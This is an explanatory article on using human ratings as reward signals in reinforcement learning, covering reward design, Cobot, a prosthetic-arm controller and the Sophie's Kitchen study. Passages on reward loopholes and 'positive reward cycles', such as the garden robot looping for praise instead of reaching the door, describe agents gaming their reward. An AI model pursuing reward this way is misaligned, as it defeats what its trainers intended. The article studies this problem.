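# Human ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning: the early systems, their limits, and the move to learned preferences

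## Reward, ratings, demonstrations and comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Usually an engineer writes a formula that produces the number, such as the points in a video game or the distance a walking robot covers. From about 2000, some researchers instead let a person watch the program and supply the number by hand, using either buttons for "good" and "bad" or a score. Ratings and other human judgements now also help to train chatbots, though this practice developed less directly from the early button-pressing systems than it seems.

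Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the word "reward" to operant conditioning, the branch of psychology in which experimenters shape animals' behaviour through its consequences. In that field, a reward measures how good an action is. The mathematical meaning is narrower, and much of the trouble with human ratings comes from the difference between the two meanings.

### A garden with six squares

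A delivery robot has to cross a garden of six squares, from the start to the door:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| path | path | path |
| start | flower bed | door |

It can drive straight across the flowers, which takes two moves, or go round them (up, right, right, down), which takes four.

The agent is the program that steers the robot. A state is the situation the agent is in, here the square the robot occupies, and an action is one move. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can be fixed ("from the start, go up") or involve chance ("from the start, toss a coin between up and right"). The reward function gives the agent a number for each step. In this garden, it gives 10 for reaching the door, −5 for entering the flower bed and 0 for any other move. The run ends when the robot reaches the door.

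What the agent tries to maximise is the sum of these numbers over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later, 8.1 after two steps and 7.29 after three. The two routes then compare as follows:

- across the flowers: −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4
- round the flowers: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 7.29

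Both sums are action values. The action value, written Q, is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking an action in a state and following a given policy from then on. Here the robot's policy is to reach the door by the shortest route that avoids the flowers. At the start, "up" therefore has an action value of 7.29 and "right" has a value of 4. The move up earns no immediate reward, so all of its value comes from later rewards.

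The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average from the same state. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the standard formula:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the policy, s the state and a the action, and V is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If the robot starts out always driving over the flowers, V is 4 and going up has an advantage of 3.29. If it picks each move half the time, V is 5.645 and the advantage of going up drops to about 1.65. Once it has learned to go up every time, V is 7.29 and the advantage is zero. The action value of going up stays at 7.29 throughout, and its advantage shrinks only because the policy changes.

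### Why the reward is hard to write

Suppose the engineer sets the penalty for the flower bed at −1, reasoning that arriving matters more than a few tulips. The route across the flowers then scores −1 + 9 = 8, compared with 7.29 for the detour, so the best policy tramples the bed on every run. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the detour the better route again, by 9.70 to 8.9. Whether the best policy spares the flowers depends on the penalty and γ together, so the engineer can't predict it from either number alone.

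People with training in the field make this kind of mistake in tasks that are hardly bigger. In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 participants an hour with a small grid in which an agent had to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the participant's reward function did worse at staying fed than the best policy for the real goal in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was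 to stay at the water and drink forever.

The participants thought aloud, so the cause is fairly clear. Most of them (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and attached numbers to the ranking. Only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time, which is all the algorithm works with. A plain reward of 1 for each fed step would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet nearly everyone wrote something more elaborate. This was a single toy task, and undergraduates who had passed a course counted as experts, so the 53% should not be applied directly to professional work. Professional work does not look much better, though. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight simple sanity checks on published reward functions for self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws.

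Better algorithms do not stop agents from exploiting loopholes in their reward functions. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to how the task is specified, since the algorithm is finding high reward, as its designers built it to do. An engineer can instead give a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else, but an agent that starts by moving at random may almost never earn the 1.

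Researchers turned to human feedback because reward functions can be hard to write. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. They give the example of a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things and which behaviours they want it to avoid. The owners could not write a reward function for this, but they can recognise a badly stacked cupboard. Zhang and colleagues compare such a person to a sports coach, who gives useful feedback without being able to match the athlete's performance. They add that human guidance can shorten the learning even where a reward function exists.

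### What each kind of signal asks of the person

A rating is an absolute judgement of one action, clip or output, such as a button press, a number, stars or a thumbs-up. The person has to watch and judge but need not be able to do the task. The hard part is keeping to one scale. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a judgement of a single item has no built-in reference point, so consistency depends entirely on the person. For example, someone may give three stars to worse behaviour after a series of bad runs than after a series of good ones.

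A demonstration is a record of a person performing the task. To give one, she takes the controls and drives up, right, right, down. The learner gets four state-action pairs, a lot of information for half a minute's work. But she has to be good at the task, and some machines move in ways that no human body can show. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner then struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. A demonstration also does not determine the reward. With γ at 0.9, any flower penalty above 1.71 makes the detour the best route, so her drive is equally consistent with penalties of 2 and 200.

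A comparison is a judgement of which of two clips or outputs is better. For example, a rater who watches one run across the flowers and one around them picks the detour. She needs neither driving skill nor a consistent rating scale, because she only judges the clips against each other. However, each answer carries at most one bit of information, and watching two clips closely can take more time and thought than pressing a button. The clips also have to be roughly comparable, which is a problem when runs start from very different situations. Inferring a reward function from comparisons requires a statistical model of how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model of 1952.

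### Four difficulties that recur

Whichever signal researchers chose, they ran into some mixture of the following.

- Human feedback is noisy: the same person may judge the same behaviour differently on two occasions, as a teacher marking essays at midnight gives grades she would not have given at breakfast.
- It is infrequent: the agent may take thousands of steps for every judgement it receives, like a new cook who hears from the diners once a month.
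- It is late: the agent has moved on by the time the person reacts, and the learner has to work out which earlier action the feedback refers to (the problem of credit assignment), as when a passenger calls out "that was our exit" well past the exit.
- It may not mean what the designer of the algorithm assumed: when a parent in the next room stops commenting on the piano practice, the playing may be fine, or the parent may have gone out.

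Delay is the easiest problem to quantify. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as the usual lag between an event and a person's feedback on it. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made between six and twenty-four decisions before the feedback arrived. A fixed correction helps, but someone has to choose it for each trainer and task. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applied the same method to a different task, reports success with a little over one second.

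Human feedback is usually too infrequent for the simplest arrangement, in which a person replaces the reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues call this usually impractical because someone would have to supply rewards at least once in every run, and the agent would have to wait for them.

Noise may be the mildest of the four. In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated an agent's behaviour on a simulated benchmark. Agents trained on rewards fitted to those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained with simulated, error-free ratings. This is thin evidence, but the result makes sense because random errors tend to cancel as judgements accumulate. Errors from a wrong assumption about what the judgements mean do not cancel, and more feedback only increases the learner's confidence in a wrong conclusion.

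### What a press of "good" amounts to

Back in the garden, the robot goes up from the start and the person presses "good". If she were reporting one of the quantities defined above, this is what the press would stand for:

| Reading of the press | While the robot still mostly crosses the flowers | Once it always goes round |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 |
| Action value | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Advantage | about 3.29 | 0 |
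| Label | right move | right move |

Each reading of the press calls for a different learner. If the press is a reward, the learner should maximize the total reward it collects over time. This can lead to positive reward cycles, loops of behaviour that collect more praise than finishing the task does. It also assumes that the same action always earns the same reward, but Lambert notes that human preferences keep changing.

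If the press is an action value, the person has already taken reaching the door into account, so adding up her presses over time would count the future twice. The learner should take the action it expects her to rate highest.

If a rating is an advantage, praise should gradually stop as the robot improves. A learner that treats ratings as action values would interpret the lack of praise as evidence that going up had become a poor move, and might unlearn it.

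If the rating is a label, its size does not matter. The learner should treat it as one vote that "up" is the correct action here, weighted by how reliable the rater is.

Zhang and colleagues report that when MacGlashan's group tested several algorithms on simulated feedback, each one's ability to settle on a good policy depended critically on receiving the type of feedback it was designed for. A later theoretical paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), analyses reward, policy and advantage feedback as separate cases.

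Surveys disagree about how some systems treat human feedback. Zhang and colleagues list Advise, a method from 2013, among those that treat feedback as reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as treating feedback as labels on the policy, which fits better, since Advise counts "right" and "wrong" votes to estimate whether an action is good. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that feedback may concern not only a particular action but also a goal the agent has guessed wrongly or a general preference.

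A designer who connects a "good" button to a learning algorithm has to choose, knowingly or not, whether to treat a person's press as a reward, an action value, an advantage, or a label that marks the action as right.

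## Cobot and a prosthetic arm: human reward fed straight to the learner

The simplest way to connect a "good" button to a learning algorithm is to treat each press as reward and let a standard algorithm maximise it, without adjusting for the fact that it came from a human. Researchers had used human teachers before 2000. Clouse and Utgoff used one in 1992, though their teacher suggested actions to the learner. Cobot, a program in an online chat community, was an early large test of reward given by ordinary users.

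### A regular in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users wander through the rooms of a mansion, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on each other. Cobot joined in September 1999 and looked to the server like any other user. According to *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), it spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room with five to twenty people. There it mostly spoke only when spoken to. It answered questions about who talked to whom and held crude conversations, some of which used sentences from the Unabomber's manifesto.

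In May 2000, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* (2001), the researchers let it act unprompted as well. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

- say nothing
- propose sports as a topic, propose politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe* (four actions)
- start a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in (two actions, one using a noun from recent talk and the other a verb phrase)
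- remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet")
- introduce two users who had not yet interacted in front of it

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Hugs and spanks also counted, as weaker rewards and punishments, because people had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them. The algorithm attributed all feedback to the most recent of the nine actions. Cobot took 63,123 actions in 153 days, on average one every three and a half minutes, so someone who took ten seconds to react would usually still reward the right one. But people also rewarded replies from Cobot's older question-answering functions, and the algorithm wrongly attributed those rewards to Cobot's last unprompted action.

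The researchers gave each user a separate policy, trained only on that user's feedback. They expected users to differ, and a few enthusiasts to supply most of the training and outweigh everyone else in a shared policy. They also had fewer than 700 examples a month, too few for an algorithm to learn from scratch which of some 250 people mattered in which situation. When several users were in the room, Cobot chose its action from a mixture of their policies. Because the policies were trained separately, nothing Cobot learned from one person helped with the next.

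Each policy depended on state features that described how active the user was, how many of the user's friends were present, which groups of verbs the user had recently typed or received, how busy the room was, which room Cobot was in, and whether anyone had recently played roll call. Another feature was always 1 while the user was present and captured tastes that did not depend on the situation. Every feature had one weight per action, and a positive weight made that action more likely.

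### Twelve events per user

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, an average of about 12 per user. The average overstates what a typical user gave, because one person, whom the researchers call User M, accounts for 594 events. Without User M the average is about 10. About one in twenty of Cobot's actions drew any response.

If twelve events are spread evenly over nine actions, each action gets one or two judgements, and a user who loves roll calls has judged the two roll-call actions about three times. A learner can form a weak estimate of the user's preference from this, but a single mistaken reward could create or erase it. The learner can find out almost nothing about when the user likes roll calls, because splitting the data by just one yes-or-no feature, such as whether other people are already playing, makes 18 combinations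 of situation and action, with less than one event for each on average. Cobot's state had at least 16 features per user, so the learner had at least 144 weights to set.

The policies came out accordingly. For most users they stayed close to a uniform choice among the nine actions, and clear preferences appeared only for a few people who kept at it:

| | Events | Events per action, if evenly spread | Learned policy | Entropy |
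|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 12 | 1.4 | for most users, close to 0.11 for every action | near 2.2 |
| User S | 69 | 8 | social commentary 0.38 | 1.93 |
| User M | 594 | 66 | roll calls 0.99 | 0.03 |

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A value of 2.2 means an even choice among nine actions, 1.93 an even choice among about seven, and 0.03 almost always choosing the same action. Cobot shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M entered the Living Room, and returned to a more even mix when User M left.

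A few policies also depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly after there had already been several, and User C's preferences changed when everyone was playing. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room. Isbell and colleagues support these interpretations with personal observations, which they call anecdotal.

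To test whether Cobot had learned, the researchers compared the average reward that Users M and S gave each action with the probability that the learned policy assigned to it. For User M, the two measures ranked the actions almost identically. This is good evidence that the algorithm fitted the rewards it received, but weaker evidence that users enjoyed Cobot more as a result. The researchers had no separate copy of LambdaMOO where they could run a non-learning version for comparison.

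### Feedback that fades

Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, but Cobot's fell. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) also plotted the amount of feedback regardless of sign, and this fell too, both across all users and for Users M and S separately. So people were responding less, and the decline in reward was not simply a shift from praise to punishment.

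One explanation is that users lost interest. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty highly, and the researchers had seen other features delight people at first and irritate them later. They planned to add new actions partly to keep Cobot interesting. The researchers' other explanation is that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour, an idea that MacGlashan's group later built into a learning algorithm. Feedback doesn't always decline, though. People training a simulated kitchen robot in a later experiment gave more of it as they went on.

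The Cobot logs don't clearly show whether users gave less feedback over time because they were bored or because they were satisfied. Isbell and colleagues take Users M and S as strong evidence for satisfaction, because both gave less feedback while Cobot was learning to match their preferences. But User M had also seen a great many roll calls by then, so boredom could explain that user's drop in feedback too.

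As a user gives fewer rewards for roll calls, a learner that treats feedback as reward lowers its estimate of their value. This is correct if the user is bored with roll calls, but a mistake if the user is content with them.

### Training an arm by key press

A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that turns electrical signals from the wearer's remaining muscles into movement. Fitting one takes repeated calibration, often with a clinician, and a wearer who wants to zip up a new backpack may not know how to express that as motor settings. In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues tried using a person's approval and disapproval to train the controller instead, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*.

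The prosthetic arm was simulated and had two moving joints, the elbow and the wrist. The muscle signals came from electrodes on one able-bodied person, who reached, relaxed or retracted an arm on cue every ten seconds. The state consisted of the two joint angles and two muscle signals, and the action was a speed for each joint. The program chose new speeds every 5 milliseconds.

The learning algorithm was an actor-critic, which has two parts. The actor is the policy. For each joint, it draws a speed from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the state. The critic estimates V, the discounted reward to expect from a state onwards. After each step the algorithm computes an error:

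$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward and s′ is the new state. Suppose the critic predicts 2.0 for the current posture and 2.1 for the next, and the person presses the key for "good", which gives a reward of 0.5. With γ at 0.99, δ is 0.5 + 2.079 − 2.0 = 0.579. The step went better than the critic predicted, so the actor moves the centre of its bell curve towards the speed it has just tried, and the critic raises its estimate for the earlier posture. A negative δ moves the centre away from that speed and lowers the estimate. The curve starts out wide, so that the arm tries many speeds, and narrows as the critic's predictions improve.

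The trainer saw the target posture superimposed on the simulated arm and could press a key to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. If the trainer pressed nothing, the reward was 0. Training covered each joint separately for 100,000 steps, then both together for another 100,000. The whole run equalled 25 minutes of arm movement and took less than ten minutes of the trainer's time. The trained controller kept both joints on target for most of the evaluation, including on muscle signals recorded on a different day.

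This was a promising small-scale demonstration. No amputee took part, and the trainer was matching a displayed target, so a computer could have calculated the reward. In a companion experiment, a computer did so, giving 1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of the target and −0.5 otherwise, and that controller also stayed on target most of the time. The human-trained arm held some postures slightly too high or too low, which Pilarski and colleagues attribute largely to what the trainer had chosen to reward.

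It is a little surprising that the timing worked, because a human reaction takes a hundred or more of the program's 5-millisecond steps. The researchers carried part of each reward over to later steps, but their formula keeps only 1% of it from one step to the next, so almost all of the reward from a key press still applies to a single step. They nevertheless report that the controller did not settle on an accurate policy without this carryover. The slow pace of the task probably helped more. The target posture stayed the same for seconds at a time, so when a press came half a second late, the arm was usually still in the posture the trainer meant to reward.

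Fading feedback would also be a problem for the prosthetic arm. If a trainer stops rewarding a behaviour that used to earn reward, the critic's errors grow and the actor starts trying a wider range of speeds. Pilarski and colleagues consider this useful when the wearer's goals have changed, but warn that prolonged inconsistency could degrade a good controller in the same way. Switching learning off after training would prevent this, but the arm would no longer adapt.

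### Steering and judging at the same time

The 2011 experiment used recorded muscle signals, so the trainer only had to judge. A real wearer would have to move the arm and rate it at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, tried this with one person and a small humanoid robot whose left elbow had to copy the movement of its right. They compared two computed rewards, human reward alone, and human reward added to a computed one. Human reward alone gave the worst tracking. They attribute this to noise in the person's feedback and possible errors in how they spread that feedback over time, and they note that concentrating on both tasks is hard.

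The following year the same researchers repeated the task in simulation with 13 people (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*). Each participant wore an armband that measured muscle activity in the right forearm, flexed the wrist when the robot's elbow bent, and pressed keys with the left hand to give the robot a reward of 1 or −0.5. In other runs the participants only steered or only gave feedback. Each run lasted about five minutes.

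Most people gave less feedback when they also had to steer, but neither the difference in total feedback nor the difference in tracking error was statistically significant. When the target began to move, participants took about 660 milliseconds to respond with their wrist, and they pressed keys noticeably less often until the robot was steady again. So the learner got the least guidance during the movements. Some participants pressed more than 400 times in a run and others far fewer, and those who gave the most feedback tended to get the best tracking.

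The study can't show whether human reward is enough by itself, because the learner also received a computed reward at every step and learned the task even without human reward.

A second 2017 paper, Mathewson and Pilarski's *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction*, replaced the people with simulated trainers and varied how often they gave feedback, how often it was correct, and how long each reward lasted. The average tracking error was 0.22 radians without feedback, 0.12 with the best combination of settings and 0.38 with the worst. The simulated trainer was right 60% of the time in the best combination and 90% in the worst, but the worst combination also had more frequent feedback and much longer-lasting rewards, so much of the praise was credited to steps that had not earned it. Timing may therefore matter more than accuracy, although the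 worst result rests on only four runs, which differed widely.

Some later work on artificial arms gave the learner more information to start from. Vasan (2017) had three able-bodied people train a prosthetic arm through demonstrations, reasoning that many amputees can still perform a movement skilfully with their other arm. In *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024), the controller first learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning only refines it.

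### Where praise can go on forever

Neither Cobot's task nor the simulated arm's had an endpoint. A program that keeps starting roll calls for User M and collecting rewards for them is doing what User M wants. An arm that holds the right posture and keeps earning praise is also doing its job. The learner in the arm study also gave little weight to rewards far in the future. With a γ of 0.99 and 200 steps a second, a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

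A task with an end point is different, because the rewards stop when the robot finishes. Suppose the person watching the garden robot gives 1 for every correct move on the way round the flower bed. With γ at 0.9, the four moves to the door earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. The robot can also move up from the start and back down, over and over. If she gives 1 for each move up and nothing for each retreat, this loop earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26, so the best policy under her rewards never reaches the door.

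She can prevent this by punishing the retreats, but only if her punishments average at least 0.39 per retreat. With the values that Mathewson and Pilarski used, 1 for good and −0.5 for bad, overlooking one retreat in four is enough to make the loop the better choice again.

The designer could instead discount future rewards more heavily. At γ = 0.5 the route to the door earns 1.88 and the loop only 1.33, even if the trainer never punishes anything. But a reward three moves away then counts for an eighth of its value, so the robot gets little guidance from praise at the door and depends on the trainer to approve the moves in between. That is easy enough in a task of four moves, but a task of several thousand would take more patience than nearly all of Cobot's users had.

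## Sophie's Kitchen: how people use a reward button

The designers of Cobot and the prosthetic arm assumed that people would press reward buttons in the way a reinforcement learning algorithm needs. In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab tested that assumption with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. They believed their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, was the first to report how people actually teach a reinforcement learning agent.

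### The game

Sophie, the robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. At the start, the shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. To bake a cake, it has to combine flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Thomaz, 2006), lists one correct sequence, which takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each, so a robot acting at random is unlikely to bake a cake. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which bring a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start.

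Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated action value for every action in every state. After each step, it adjusts the estimate for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term with "max" is the highest estimate for any action available in the new state s′. The discount factor γ was 0.75 and the learning rate α was 0.3, so each update moved the estimate 30% of the way towards the reward plus 0.75 times that maximum. Sophie chose the action with the highest estimate, and picked at random among the top actions when their estimates were nearly equal.

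Trainers gave Sophie rewards from −1 to 1 by dragging the mouse. Dragging up drew a green box for a positive reward, and dragging down drew a red box for a negative one. Trainers could also click on an object first, and the instructions said this told Sophie that the reward was about that object. The researchers added this option only to study what people were trying to communicate. The algorithm ignored the object and treated the reward like any other.

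Eighteen people from the MIT campus community trained Sophie until they thought it could bake the cake alone. Their pay depended partly on how well it then did. Thomaz and colleagues report that all but one succeeded. However, a software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, and some analyses cover only the 13 people who completed the task, so the success rate is approximate.

The percentages are rough because the study had so few participants and only one task. The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which the researchers considered above average for the population. That probably makes the findings more worrying, since people who know something about learning algorithms should be more likely than others to use a reward signal as intended.

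### Rewards for what Sophie should do next

The instructions described rewards as feedback on something Sophie had done, but many participants used them to give directions instead. Eight of the 18 participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the last object Sophie had used. In interviews, many said they had been pointing out the object they wanted Sophie to use next or to avoid.

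The researchers then looked for rewards that could hardly be feedback on something Sophie had done. If Sophie is facing the shelf and the trainer rewards an empty bowl sitting on it, she has not done anything with the bowl yet, so the trainer presumably wants her to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues call these anticipatory rewards.

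This test is good but not conclusive. In the 28-action sequence, Sophie fetches the tray last, so a trainer who clicks on the tray at that point may be praising Sophie for turning back to the shelf. Some participants also said they had not understood what object rewards meant to Sophie. But the interviews support the researchers' interpretation, and these exceptions probably don't explain most of the 15 cases.

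A bigger limitation is that all this evidence comes from object rewards, and clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it. An ordinary "good" button doesn't let people point at anything. The experiment therefore shows that people want to give directions, but not how many presses of an ordinary button are meant as directions.

Even one such press can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose all of Sophie's estimates are 0. Sophie picks up the flour and puts it back on the shelf. The trainer wants the bowl next, so she clicks on it and sends a reward of 1. The algorithm credits the reward to the last action, putting the flour back:

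$$0 + 0.3 \times (1 + 0.75 \times 0 - 0) = 0.3$$

The estimate for picking up the bowl, which is what the trainer was asking for, is still 0. (The thesis also mentions a built-in penalty of 0.04 per step. Including it would make the new estimate 0.288.)

The mistake can then spread. If Sophie happens to pick up the flour again, it reaches a state with an action worth 0.3, so the estimate for picking up the flour rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.0675. That is slightly higher than the estimate for picking up the bowl, though the algorithm may treat the two as equal if the gap is small enough. Sophie then puts the flour back, because that action has the highest estimate.

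If the trainer sends nothing, the estimate for putting the flour back falls from 0.3 to about 0.23, and the mistake gradually fades. But if she repeats her hint about the bowl because Sophie didn't respond to it the first time, the estimate rises to about 0.53, and each further hint makes Sophie more likely to keep handling the flour.

Correcting for human reaction time would not help with anticipatory rewards, because it assigns a reward to an earlier action when the person meant it for a later one. Thomaz and colleagues point out that researchers had studied delayed rewards, but that rewards for an action the agent was about to take were new to reinforcement learning.

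One later solution was to give these rewards their own buttons. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) did this for TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's ratings. Trainers had two buttons for judging what the agent had done and two for judging what it seemed to intend. They can use the second pair only if the agent makes its intentions visible, as a cat does when it crouches before pouncing.

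### Mostly praise, and more of it over time

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement alone does not explain the bias. Q-learning cannot account for such a bias, which can lead to positive reward cycles like the garden robot's loop.

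Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. People may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. They may also have stopped giving negative rewards because these seemed to have no effect. After a punishment, Sophie lowered an estimate and carried on, so it could easily seem to have ignored the trainer.

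In a later experiment, people who had a separate button for encouragement used the main reward signal less for that purpose, which gives some further support to the encouragement explanation. Both explanations could still be partly right, since someone can encourage a learner and also give up on punishments that don't seem to work.

Encouragement is hard for any learning algorithm to use, because "good" may mean "keep trying" rather than judge the action. In that case, it isn't a reward, an action value, an advantage or a label. An anticipatory reward is easier to use, because it works as a label once the algorithm has identified the future action it refers to.

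The participants also gave feedback often, averaging 0.77 rewards per action, far more than Cobot's users gave. The rate rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many people were giving about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the rate to fall, partly because of the Cobot results.

Their explanation is that people worked out how Sophie learned. Many described it as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. Q-learning does look like this from the outside, because its results often become visible only when the agent starts again after a failure. Once people saw that their rewards were working, they gave more, although Q-learning benefits more from rewards early in training. Many also tried object rewards at first, then stopped after correctly concluding that clicking on an object made no difference.

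These results don't necessarily conflict with Cobot's. Sophie's trainers took part in a single paid session, which the researchers expected to last 20 to 40 minutes, so they had little time to get bored. They were also supposed to end the session once they were satisfied with Sophie, so the experiment was unlikely to show whether satisfied trainers stop giving feedback.

Either way, the same amount of praise means different things at different points in training. If a trainer rewards every second correct action early on and every correct action later, the algorithm treats the extra rewards as evidence that those actions are worth more, even though the trainer doesn't like them any more than before.

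### Letting the trainer guide Sophie

Thomaz and her colleagues then changed Sophie to fit how people were teaching it. The most direct change was to give trainers a separate way to give directions. They could now right-click on an object to draw a yellow square around it, meaning "pay attention to this". Before each action, Sophie waited 1.5 seconds for a direction. If one came, it chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise, it chose in the usual way. Trainers still gave rewards with the left mouse button, but they could no longer give object rewards.

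Thomaz first tested this herself on a simplified version of the task, training ten agents with guidance and ten without. Guidance reduced the average number of actions needed to learn the task from 151.5 to 92.6. Ordinary players then used the full set of kitchen objects, and their agents gained even more:

| Average per agent | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training rounds needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
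| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed rounds | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

These gains are large and statistically significant, but they don't show that misread rewards had been slowing Sophie down. A yellow square narrows the choice before Sophie acts, which gives the learner information that a reward doesn't contain. It would therefore help even if every reward had been perfectly clear. The practical case for a guidance button is still strong, because people were already trying to give this information and the button let the algorithm use it.

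Another version of the game showed people when Sophie needed guidance, to try to improve the guidance they gave. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at each object involved in the actions it rated highest, so it spent longer looking around when it had no clear favourite.

Thomaz tested this with people who played online, and compared when they gave guidance. With the gaze behaviour, 48% of their guidance came when Sophie had three or more top-rated actions to choose from, up from 36% without it. The share that came when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (Cases with exactly three options count in both groups, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

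Thomaz concludes that people gave more guidance when Sophie needed it than when it didn't. This is plausible, but the gaze behaviour also made Sophie wait longer when it had more options, which gave players more time to click. Some of the difference may come from that extra time, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Undoing a mistake

The last change concerned negative rewards and is also the subject of Thomaz and Breazeal's *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007). In her thesis, Thomaz argues that praise and punishment are not simply opposites. Praise means that the learner's last action was good. Punishment means that action was bad, but it can also mean that the learner is now in a bad situation and should get out of it.

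Sophie's new "undo" response used both meanings. After a reward below −0.25, Sophie updated its estimate as before and then reversed its last action if it could. For example, it turned right after turning left, or put down an object it had just picked up. It couldn't reverse using one object on another, because an egg, for example, can't be taken back out of batter.

Thomaz compared this with the original algorithm in an online experiment with 97 people. To shorten the game, she removed the bowl and spoon, so players only had to get Sophie to put flour and eggs in the tray and the tray in the oven.

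| Average per agent | Original algorithm | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rounds | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed rounds before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 48 | 42 |

The reduction in failures is the clearest result. The fall in total actions was not statistically significant, so undo may not have made training much shorter. But it helped people reach their first success sooner, which matters when a trainer has limited patience. Fewer failures would also be valuable for a physical robot, which repeated failures could break.

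The undo response works only if Sophie reverses the action the trainer meant to punish. Suppose Sophie turns the wrong way, turns back, and only then receives the punishment for the first turn. It will reverse the correction and end up facing the wrong way again. The game reduced this risk by pausing briefly after each action so the trainer could respond, but a robot that makes a decision every few milliseconds can't wait for a person each time.

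## TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's ratings

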